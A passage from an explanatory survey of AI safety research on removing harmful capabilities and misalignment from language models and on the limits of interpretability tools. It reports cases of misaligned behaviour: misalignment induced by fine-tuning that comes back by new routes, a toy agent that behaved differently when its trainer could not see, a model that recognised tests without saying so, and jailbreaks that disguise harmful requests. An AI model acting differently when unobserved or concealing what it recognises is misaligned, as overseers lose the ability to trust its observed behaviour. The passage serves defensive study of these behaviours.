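Without the penalty, a model trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. The strongest penalty reduced this to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. A weaker penalty gave a better balance across six kinds of harmful training. It cut misalignment by 93 per cent on average, but raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by 4 per cent.

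These results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To test whether layers after the penalised one had learned to work around the penalty, they froze those layers and repeated the training. The misalignment still returned. In another test, while the retrained model generated answers, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. This eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal must already have been present at that layer.

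They then searched layer 20 again and found new features that could steer misalignment. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower during extended training. The model most likely learned to carry the same signal along directions that the original 20 features did not cover. This new route developed through training, whereas self-repair happens as soon as a component is missing. The experiment is a deliberately harsh test, since developers would rarely keep training on bad advice, but a fixed list of features was not enough to prevent the behaviour.

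### Relearning tests

Relearning tests look for dangerous knowledge that an edit has only hidden. Researchers fine-tune the edited model briefly and see how much comes back.

A naive version of the test has an obvious flaw. If researchers erase the year in which the World Health Organization was founded and then train the model on "1948", a correct answer proves only that they taught it the year again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that give no clue to one another:

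1. Choose a set of unrelated facts that the model knows, and divide it into groups T and V.
2. Apply the removal method to both groups.
3. Retrain the edited model on the facts in T.
4. Test it on the facts in V.

If the model now answers questions about V, the answers must have been in its weights all along, because it did not learn them from T. The retraining made them accessible again.

Their strict definition of removal comes from information theory. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the removal method. The method has removed the answer if

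I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about the other. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the edited weights should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the relearning test serves as an approximation.

Deeb and Roger applied three removal methods to Llama 3 8B, using questions about the dates of historical events, general academic knowledge and hazardous subjects. One method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted topic and preserves them elsewhere. When they tuned the methods so that the model lost little of its other abilities, retraining on T restored accuracy on V to at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

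That figure somewhat overstates the hidden knowledge because the tests were multiple choice, so some correct answers would come from guessing. If the original model scored 60 per cent and guessing would score 25, a recovery of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 53. That is 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 79 per cent, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

If the facts don't return after retraining, the evidence is weaker, because the retraining may have been too short or badly chosen, or the removal method may have made fine-tuning harder. A later section discusses methods designed to do this.

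### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, argued that many earlier methods fail such tests because they don't target the weights that encode the knowledge. Their method, PISCES, uses sparse autoencoders to find those weights. The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum,

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

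where each vector v is fixed in the model's weights and each number a depends on the input. An autoencoder trained on the block's outputs can therefore break the vectors themselves into features. To erase Harry Potter, for example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for features that promote words connected with the books and checked them by hand. They then edited the vectors containing those features most strongly and wrote the new versions into the model.

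The edit set the unwanted features to negative values instead of zero. An edited vector may therefore push against the concept whenever the vector is active, and could offset contributions from parts of the model that the edit did not reach. If so, some of the measured erasure would be suppression, even though the change to the weights is permanent.

They tested 11 concepts, including guns, golf and uranium, with 50 questions on each. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each model's original accuracy. For the last column, they retrained the model on text about the erased concept after removing any passage that contained an answer. MEMIT, one of the rival methods, edits facts individually.

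| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

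On Llama, PISCES and RMU scored almost the same before retraining on the erased concept, similar topics and general knowledge, so a developer who checked only those would have had no reason to prefer either. After retraining, the model edited with RMU had recovered nearly all of the erased knowledge, and the one edited with PISCES about two thirds. The other columns still matter because, on Gemma, the model edited with MEMIT resisted relearning as well as the one edited with PISCES but had lost much of its other knowledge.

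PISCES is therefore the best of these methods, but it did not fully remove the concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited only MLP blocks, and attention heads may store some of the knowledge. The method also depends on the autoencoder having learned a clear feature for the concept. It worked well for golf and baseball but less well for uranium, which is a drawback for using it on hazardous material. Retraining was a more revealing test than adversarial prompts, which had a negligible effect in preliminary tests.

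### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

PISCES assumes that to change what a model knows, one should first find where the model stores that knowledge. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. For the prompt "Paris is located in", this means corrupting "Paris" with noise, restoring the clean activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measuring how much of the probability of "France" returns. They then edited the MLP weights in one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If the assumption were right, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

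Tracing results had almost no relationship to editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits. More than 96 per cent of edits succeeded in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict. But tracing also didn't predict which facts would be easier to change within a layer.

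An edit can change a model's answer by altering information on its way to the output, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact. Researchers had often treated success as confirmation that they had found the right place. Hase and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere, or worked better.

They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most useful for an artificial task designed to resemble it, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing result.

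Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem is the kind of localisation used. Causal tracing and similar methods measure a component's effect on the output, which favours components that turn stored knowledge into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the components that retrieve the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers on the activations after each layer to predict which sport an athlete plays, and took the layers where the sport rapidly became readable as the ones that retrieve it.

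They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the components that one of the two methods had selected. Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. After retraining on the correct sports of half the athletes, models edited through causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the erased facts about the other half, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited at the lookup layers.

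After the edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still read the athletes' true sports from the early layers almost perfectly. Those edits had changed only later processing, which may be why a different question format could bypass them and retraining could undo them. The edits to the lookup layers altered the information earlier, so less of it seems to have reached the rest of the model.

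The two studies agree about causal tracing, and Guo and colleagues confirmed that edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. But Hase and colleagues judged edits mainly by whether they changed the answer, while Guo and colleagues also asked whether the change would last. An edit almost anywhere can change the answer, but its location seems to affect how hard the old answer is to recover. The evidence for the relearning advantage comes from a single task, because the erased facts in the other tasks were too easy or too hard to relearn for a useful comparison.

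Choosing the right features also helped in the misalignment experiments. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, worked less well or not at all. The features that worked better had all passed a causal test.

### Evidence for removal

Nadaf tested for suppressed behaviour without the further training that relearning requires. If an edit has removed a disposition, it should take a stronger push along the persona directions to bring the misalignment back. Nadaf edited the weights of the Qwen model so that they no longer wrote along those directions, then added the directions back in increasing amounts. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one and responded slightly more strongly to further increases. Nadaf also extracted the persona directions again from the edited model,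 and about 97 per cent of them lay within the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

Two other weight edits also failed to remove the disposition selectively. In one, the persona component made up only 0.3 per cent of the change that harmful fine-tuning had made to the weights, so subtracting it had little effect. All three edits translated activation directions into weight changes in the same general way, and a better method might work. Nadaf tested only one model, and relied mainly on the relative probabilities of prepared answers because openly misaligned answers were too rare in some experiments.

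The toxic persona feature can give early warning of misalignment in an ordinary model. In the OpenAI experiments, it became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in the tests. After an ablation, however, the feature is inactive because the developers switched it off, so its inactivity is not evidence about whether other routes to the behaviour remain. The developers would need to search again for features that had taken over its role, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did.

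Whether suppression is good enough depends on what people can do to the model. A company that lets customers send only text may be satisfied if the behaviour stays hidden under every prompt it can find. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the 65 per cent recovery that Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured on Llama is more relevant. A company that offers customers fine-tuning is in a similar position, even if it keeps the weights private.

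Deeb and Roger found signs that removal methods look more robust when the unwanted facts come from recent fine-tuning than when the model learned them in its original training. In the misalignment studies, researchers tried to remove behaviour they had just induced, so their results may overstate how well removal would work on harmful behaviours learned in original training.

Even a perfect reversal of the harmful fine-tuning would have left the model capable of giving misaligned answers, because the original model already had that capability. Nadaf added the persona directions to the activations of the original Qwen model, which had received no harmful training and gave no misaligned answers in the test. At the highest dose within the planned range, 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and nearly all were coherent.

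## Can training make a harmful capability easier to remove?

The researchers in the previous section mostly searched finished models for a harmful capability, and much of what they removed came back with further training. One response is to decide in advance where the model will store the capability, so that developers don't have to search for it. They reserve a small part of the network before training, confine what the model learns from harmful material to that part, and delete the part when training ends.

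### Gradient routing

Training normally adjusts every parameter after every batch of examples. For each parameter, the gradient gives the direction that reduces the model's error, and the training program moves the parameter slightly that way. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these adjustments, so that a given example changes only the parameters the developers chose for it.

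The version called selective gradient masking is the easiest to follow. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, divide the parameters into a reserved part F and everything else, R. In their largest model, F contained 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The procedure is:

1. Label some of the training text as harmful and some as safe, and leave the rest unlabelled.
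2. On harmful text, run the whole model but set the gradients for R to zero, so that only F changes.
3. On safe text, set F to zero while the model runs, so that R learns to work without it.
4. On unlabelled text, train every parameter as usual.
5. When training ends, set F to zero permanently.

The last step is a zero ablation, but it should cause less accidental damage because the third step has trained the rest of the network to work with those zeros.

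Cloud and colleagues had masked activations instead of parameters. If a is an activation and m is a mask of 0 or 1, they replaced a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The result always equals a, so the mask changes what the model learns from an example without changing its prediction. Shilov and colleagues moved the mask to the parameters because blocking an activation also alters the gradients of other parameters, and still lets harmful text change some of the shared ones.

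### Why not leave the harmful text out?

Developers who can label harmful text could delete it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In the final stage of training, a weaker version kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

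A model trained on filtered data still learns from every harmful document the filter misses. Gradient routing handles these misses better, because what the model learns from unlabelled harmful text also tends to end up in the reserved part of the model. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

Suppose a model reads an unlabelled article about viruses. The reserved part has already learned enough virology from labelled articles for the model to give the correct next word a probability of 0.9. The error signal for that word is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Without the reserved part, the probability might have been 0.2 and the signal 0.8. The rest of the network therefore gets a signal only an eighth as strong to learn the same virology.

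This explanation requires the reserved part to be active when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that uses separate modules for harmful and harmless text and runs only one at a time. Deleting the module for harmful text removed what the model had learned about the unwanted subject only when every harmful example was labelled.

Absorption can also spread beyond the labelled subject. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

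Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the harmful subject. When they later gave it Spanish text without masking, the gradients fell mainly on the reserved parameters. The evidence from the other parameters was less clear, since Spanish and English text produced gradients of similar size there. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a gradient's direction may matter more than its size.

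They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 per cent. For a filter that misses the same text, leakage is 100 per cent by definition. In their 64-million-parameter model, it stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent even when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. However, this is an average over a whole language. With a dangerous subject, a few leaked instructions might matter more than the other 99 per cent.

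Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each subject to every MLP block. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer could then switch on any combination of the four for a trusted customer.

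Each model's score on a subject is the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. When half the training data had no labels, the ablated GRAM model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, and a model trained on filtered data scored 0.85. Much of the score reflects general knowledge of language, so a score of 0.60 can still be consistent with removal. In a simpler experiment with fully labelled children's stories, a model that had never seen stories on one topic still scored 0.65 on them.

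### Does the capability come back?

Relearning tests give the best evidence about whether these methods remove a capability or only hide it. The four studies used very different amounts of retraining.

| Method | Parameters | Retraining text on the removed subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | 0.7 billion | 2 documents | Loss on the subject stayed 0.18 above its original level |
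| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 92 million tokens | Loss returned to that of an ordinary model |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | Up to 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens | About as resistant as a filtered model |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Scores on biothreat questions stayed low |

Any model can learn biology from enough biology text, so the second row doesn't necessarily show a failure. The useful test is whether the model relearns the subject faster than one that never knew it. After Shilov and colleagues removed biology from their masked model, which was trained on Wikipedia, it needed as much retraining as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A finished model from which they removed biology with RMU, the unlearning method described in the previous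 section, recovered after only 13 million tokens. The masked model was slightly worse at everything, which could also have slowed its relearning. When they allowed for this, its advantage over a model trained with only the biology articles left out disappeared in the later stages of retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the main comparison method, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The same retraining left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged.

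O'Brien and colleagues retrained on only about three times as many tokens as Shilov and colleagues. They ran 10,000 steps rather than 350, but each step used about 30,000 tokens, compared with about 260,000 tokens of biology in Shilov and colleagues' test. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think good training material may be harder to get. The fairly harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its creators more than $200,000.

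The GRAM result is weaker evidence of lasting removal because the retraining was brief. Roland and colleagues describe this retraining as a test against a limited attacker, and expect much more retraining to partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

### The cost to other abilities

Deleting a part of the network reserved for a harmful capability can also damage other capabilities. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of their 0.7-billion-parameter model. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biothreat text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the ablation alone was not specific. The removal also depended on repairing the model, which they did with 32 steps of training on general text. After they then retrained it on the two biothreat documents, its loss was 0.03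 above the original level on general text and 0.18 above it on biothreat text.

Selective gradient masking did less damage. Shilov and colleagues' model matched the general knowledge of an ordinary model trained with about 5 per cent less computation. It also retained more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the model trained without those subjects, but less of biology. GRAM needed no more training computation than an ordinary model, although its modules enlarged the active MLP blocks by up to 10 per cent.

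Masking can make a capability easier to remove even if nobody deletes the reserved parameters. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models on Wikipedia, one without masking and the others with masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. More masking made the activations for biology text more distinct from those for other text. The researchers then left the reserved parameters in place and tried to remove knowledge of biology with three ordinary unlearning methods.

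Under two of the three unlearning methods, the models with the most masking lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the unmasked model for the same loss of biology knowledge. Under the third, the benefit was small and uncertain. The training text and unlearning methods were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The separation of biology may not explain all of it, since masking could have changed other things. Still, this is the most direct evidence that training can make a capability easier to remove later.

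These experiments used small models, and most measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers to make circuits easier to find without choosing a harm in advance. After each update, the training program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

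Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict computer code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. It has 9 connections among 12 nodes, which are units such as single neurons or channels of an attention head. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text.

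In another task, the model has to work out whether a list is inside another list. Its circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that they understood the circuit than another ablation on the original prompts would have been.

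Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In early experiments, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with mappings between the two sets of activations, so that a sparse model might help explain an ordinary one.

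Small circuits can also mislead. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes an attempt to repeat Gao and colleagues' work with simple English stories, which mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The author then searched for a circuit that would follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", a nonsense task the model had no reason to learn. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 per cent accuracy, so it had assembled a circuit for something the model doesn't do. The author attributes this to the search method, not to sparse training. The post used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation.

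Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the active neurons instead of the weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at once. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their small model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95 per cent of that probability with all the other neurons switched off. Ablating those 11 neurons lowered the probability to about 0.20, a fifth of its original value. If the output had been harmful, ablating even this unusually clear circuit would not have removed it.

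A circuit found on one task may do other things on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for explanations of single weights that hold across all the training text. Such explanations could help developers predict what else an ablation will damage.

### Which premises become stronger?

Inferring safety from an ablation means assuming that the ablated circuit was the only route to the behaviour. Gradient routing supports this assumption better than searching a finished model can, because absorption leaves little training pressure on the rest of the network to learn a second route. Developers can also compare the ablated model with one trained without the harmful text. Sparse training helps them find a route, but it doesn't stop the network from learning others.

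Removing knowledge also makes the choice of test prompts less critical. If a model never learned how to culture a virus, rewording the question won't produce the answer. This is true only to the extent that the knowledge was removed, and a model can still infer some facts it never read.

None of these methods helps with a harm that nobody thought to label. Routing and filtering require developers to choose the subjects even earlier than ordinary ablation does. If developers discover a new danger after training, no reserved part of the model will contain it, so they must retrain the model or search it in the usual way.

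Some dangerous skills are also made up of harmless ones. A model that can write network software and find bugs in other people's programs has much of what it needs to break into a computer. Cloud and colleagues describe the same problem in biology, where a model might learn enough from general sources to help with a weapon, but a filter broad enough to prevent that could make the model useless to biologists. They hope routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities, but accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it.

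The missing information can also be supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology papers and gave each model the relevant abstract with each question. The models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding the method that scrambles activations on harmful text made supplying the abstracts less effective, but no combination of defences they tested withstood both retraining and supplied text. A model with a search tool could find such abstracts itself, although so could its user. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to supplied text too.

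A model's tendencies are even harder to remove by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

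Cloud and colleagues separated two tendencies in a toy experiment. They trained a program to move around a grid of 25 squares, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainer could only sometimes see which of the two the program had reached, and the program could detect when. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when the trainer could see and to head for a nearby ghost otherwise. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the attempts with visible outcomes into separate diamond and ghost modules, then kept only the diamond module. The resulting program did better than the one trained ordinarily, even when the trainer could see only 1 per cent of outcomes. But the method works only if the remaining module can act sensibly by itself, which Cloud and colleagues say is not true in general.

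## How much of a model do the explanations cover?

Suppose a team examines a chatbot with the best interpretability tools, ablates everything that looks harmful, and finds no harmful replies in its tests. The team could still have missed something in three ways. The tools may have captured only part of the model's computation. The dangerous prompts may be unlike any on which the team checked its explanation. Or the model may cause a kind of harm that nobody on the team thought of. Better tools help with the first problem and more test prompts help with the second, but neither will necessarily reveal kinds of harm the team hasn't considered.

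### Measuring what the tools miss

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of features plus a remainder e. Researchers call its full set of features a dictionary, and the simplest measure of coverage is the size of the remainder:

unexplained variance = average |e|² ÷ average |h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0.1 means that the dictionary accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the activations.

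This measure treats all variation alike, although the model may ignore some of it and depend heavily on the rest. Loss recovery measures how much the remainder matters to the model's predictions. Researchers feed the model the dictionary's reconstruction without e, and compare the loss with that of the intact model and that of a model whose activations they have ablated at the same point:

loss recovery = (L ablated − L reconstructed) ÷ (L ablated − L intact)

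The loss recovery score depends on the kind of ablation used as the baseline. Suppose the loss is 2.0 in the intact model and 2.2 with the dictionary's reconstruction. If zero ablation raises the loss to 10, loss recovery is 97.5 per cent. If mean ablation raises it only to 4, the same dictionary scores 90 per cent.

Behavioural coverage is closer to what a safety claim needs. It is the share of examples of a chosen behaviour that the explanation reproduces or correctly predicts. The three measures can disagree. For example, a dictionary tested on 50,000 replies of equal length, five of them harmful, could work well on the ordinary replies but capture nothing distinctive about the harmful ones.

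| | Ordinary replies | Harmful replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 49,995 | 5 | 50,000 |
| Unexplained variance (per cent) | 10 | 100 | 10.01 |
| Loss, intact model | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Loss, reconstruction | 2.02 | 8.00 | 2.02 |
| Loss, activations ablated | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Loss recovery (per cent) | 99.75 | 25 | 99.74 |
| Behavioural coverage (per cent) | 100 | 0 | 99.99 |

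A developer who saw only the last column would miss the dictionary's failure on the harmful replies and think that it explained nearly everything. The unexplained variance is 10.01 per cent, and it would have been 10 per cent if the dictionary had handled the harmful replies as well as the others, a difference too small to notice. To find the failure, the developer needs some harmful replies to score separately.

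Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely next words in the full model's output. An explanation of that part could do well on common continuations but leave out most of the network, and a rare harmful reply might depend on what it leaves out.

Researchers also sample features at random and report how many they can interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, point out that this doesn't penalise a dictionary for features that are hard to interpret and very often active. If 99 features out of 100 are clear but the other one fires on half of all words, a score of 99 per cent is misleading. The team tried weighting each feature by how often it fires. This gives a fairer picture of everyday text but almost no weight to rare features, which may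 matter most for safety.

### From feature dictionaries to attribution graphs

In 2024, it was an open question whether feature dictionaries would work on commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's current models. The largest had 34 million features. The dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in those activations, and their features included some for deception, power-seeking and insecure code.

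The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Chemical elements that people often write about almost always had a feature, while obscure ones didn't. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, so making them larger seemed to be part of the solution.

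A dictionary for one layer lists concepts without showing how the model uses them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace whole computations in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features across all the layers substitute for the MLP neurons. They drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time, showing which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. To test a graph, they suppressed some of its features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

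The researchers roughly estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Amodei's example about the capital of the state containing Dallas comes from this work. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which supports the idea that it reaches its answer through Texas. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

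Anything the replacement model's features fail to reconstruct enters the graph as an error node, which influences the answer but has no explanation. In one test, Anthropic's researchers disguised a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost everything on the prompt's tokens was error, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. People trying to get past a model's safeguards often write strange prompts like this one, and the features are likely to fit such prompts worst.

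The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model choosing the letter next to the correct year, but not how it had identified that year. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap with a method that explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds them to the graphs.

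A standard graph shows only active features, so it can omit a feature whose suppression affected the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default until a familiar name suppresses them. A jailbreak that worked by suppressing a refusal feature could be hard to see for the same reason.

A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhyming poems, in about half of the poems they found features for the planned rhyme before the line began. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned with features that the replacement model lacked. If researchers looked for a plan to deceive the user and found none, the same uncertainty would be a safety problem. Lindsey and colleagues warned of "a very significant likelihood" that their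 method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

### Can a dictionary find harmful intent?

Coverage scores are useful to developers only if a dictionary with a better score is better at some practical task. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some of them disguised by jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

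The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The alternative probe could use only a few dictionary features. If the dictionary had isolated the right concepts, this probe should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so have worked better on new jailbreaks.

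The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect. A single dictionary feature couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 features fit it and also worked on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new datasets. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

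Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, and it did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the original activations. The reconstruction had lost some of the information about harmful intent. If a developer ablated every harmful-intent feature in such a dictionary but left the unreconstructed part of each activation in place, that information would still be in the model.

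The dictionary did help in one way, by quickly exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which the team then removed. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could do this about as well, though they did not rule out other uses for dictionaries. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, adds that a better reconstruction score may not mean better results on tasks people care about. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, similarly said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve such scores, and that he didn't think he had learned much from it about whether the technique was useful.

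DeepMind gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results. In reply, the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few understandable concepts. That idea could be false, so even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe cope with new jailbreaks. He also thought that harmful intent was a poor choice of task, because developers can collect plenty of labelled examples and train an ordinary probe on them. In his view, interpretability should be more useful where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem.

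One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, including this one, and that the size of the gap still suggested the dictionary had not found the right concepts. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction counts against dictionaries specifically. His objection is a good reason not to judge interpretability by the few-feature probes, but it doesn't account for the result of the probe trained on the reconstruction. That probe measured lost information and would have matched the original if the dictionary had kept everything relevant.

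Marks thought many people had valued dictionaries as a step towards "enumerative safety", Olah's hope of checking a complete list of features. Marks had never relied on that plan, and agreed that those who had should lower their expectations. DeepMind and Anthropic have both since moved away from it. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed at a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety within 18 months.

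Newer tools also try to avoid the limits of a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Words can express concepts too rare to have their own features. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and a description can omit anything that contributes little to the reconstruction, so this method's coverage can also be incomplete.

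### Features that almost never fire

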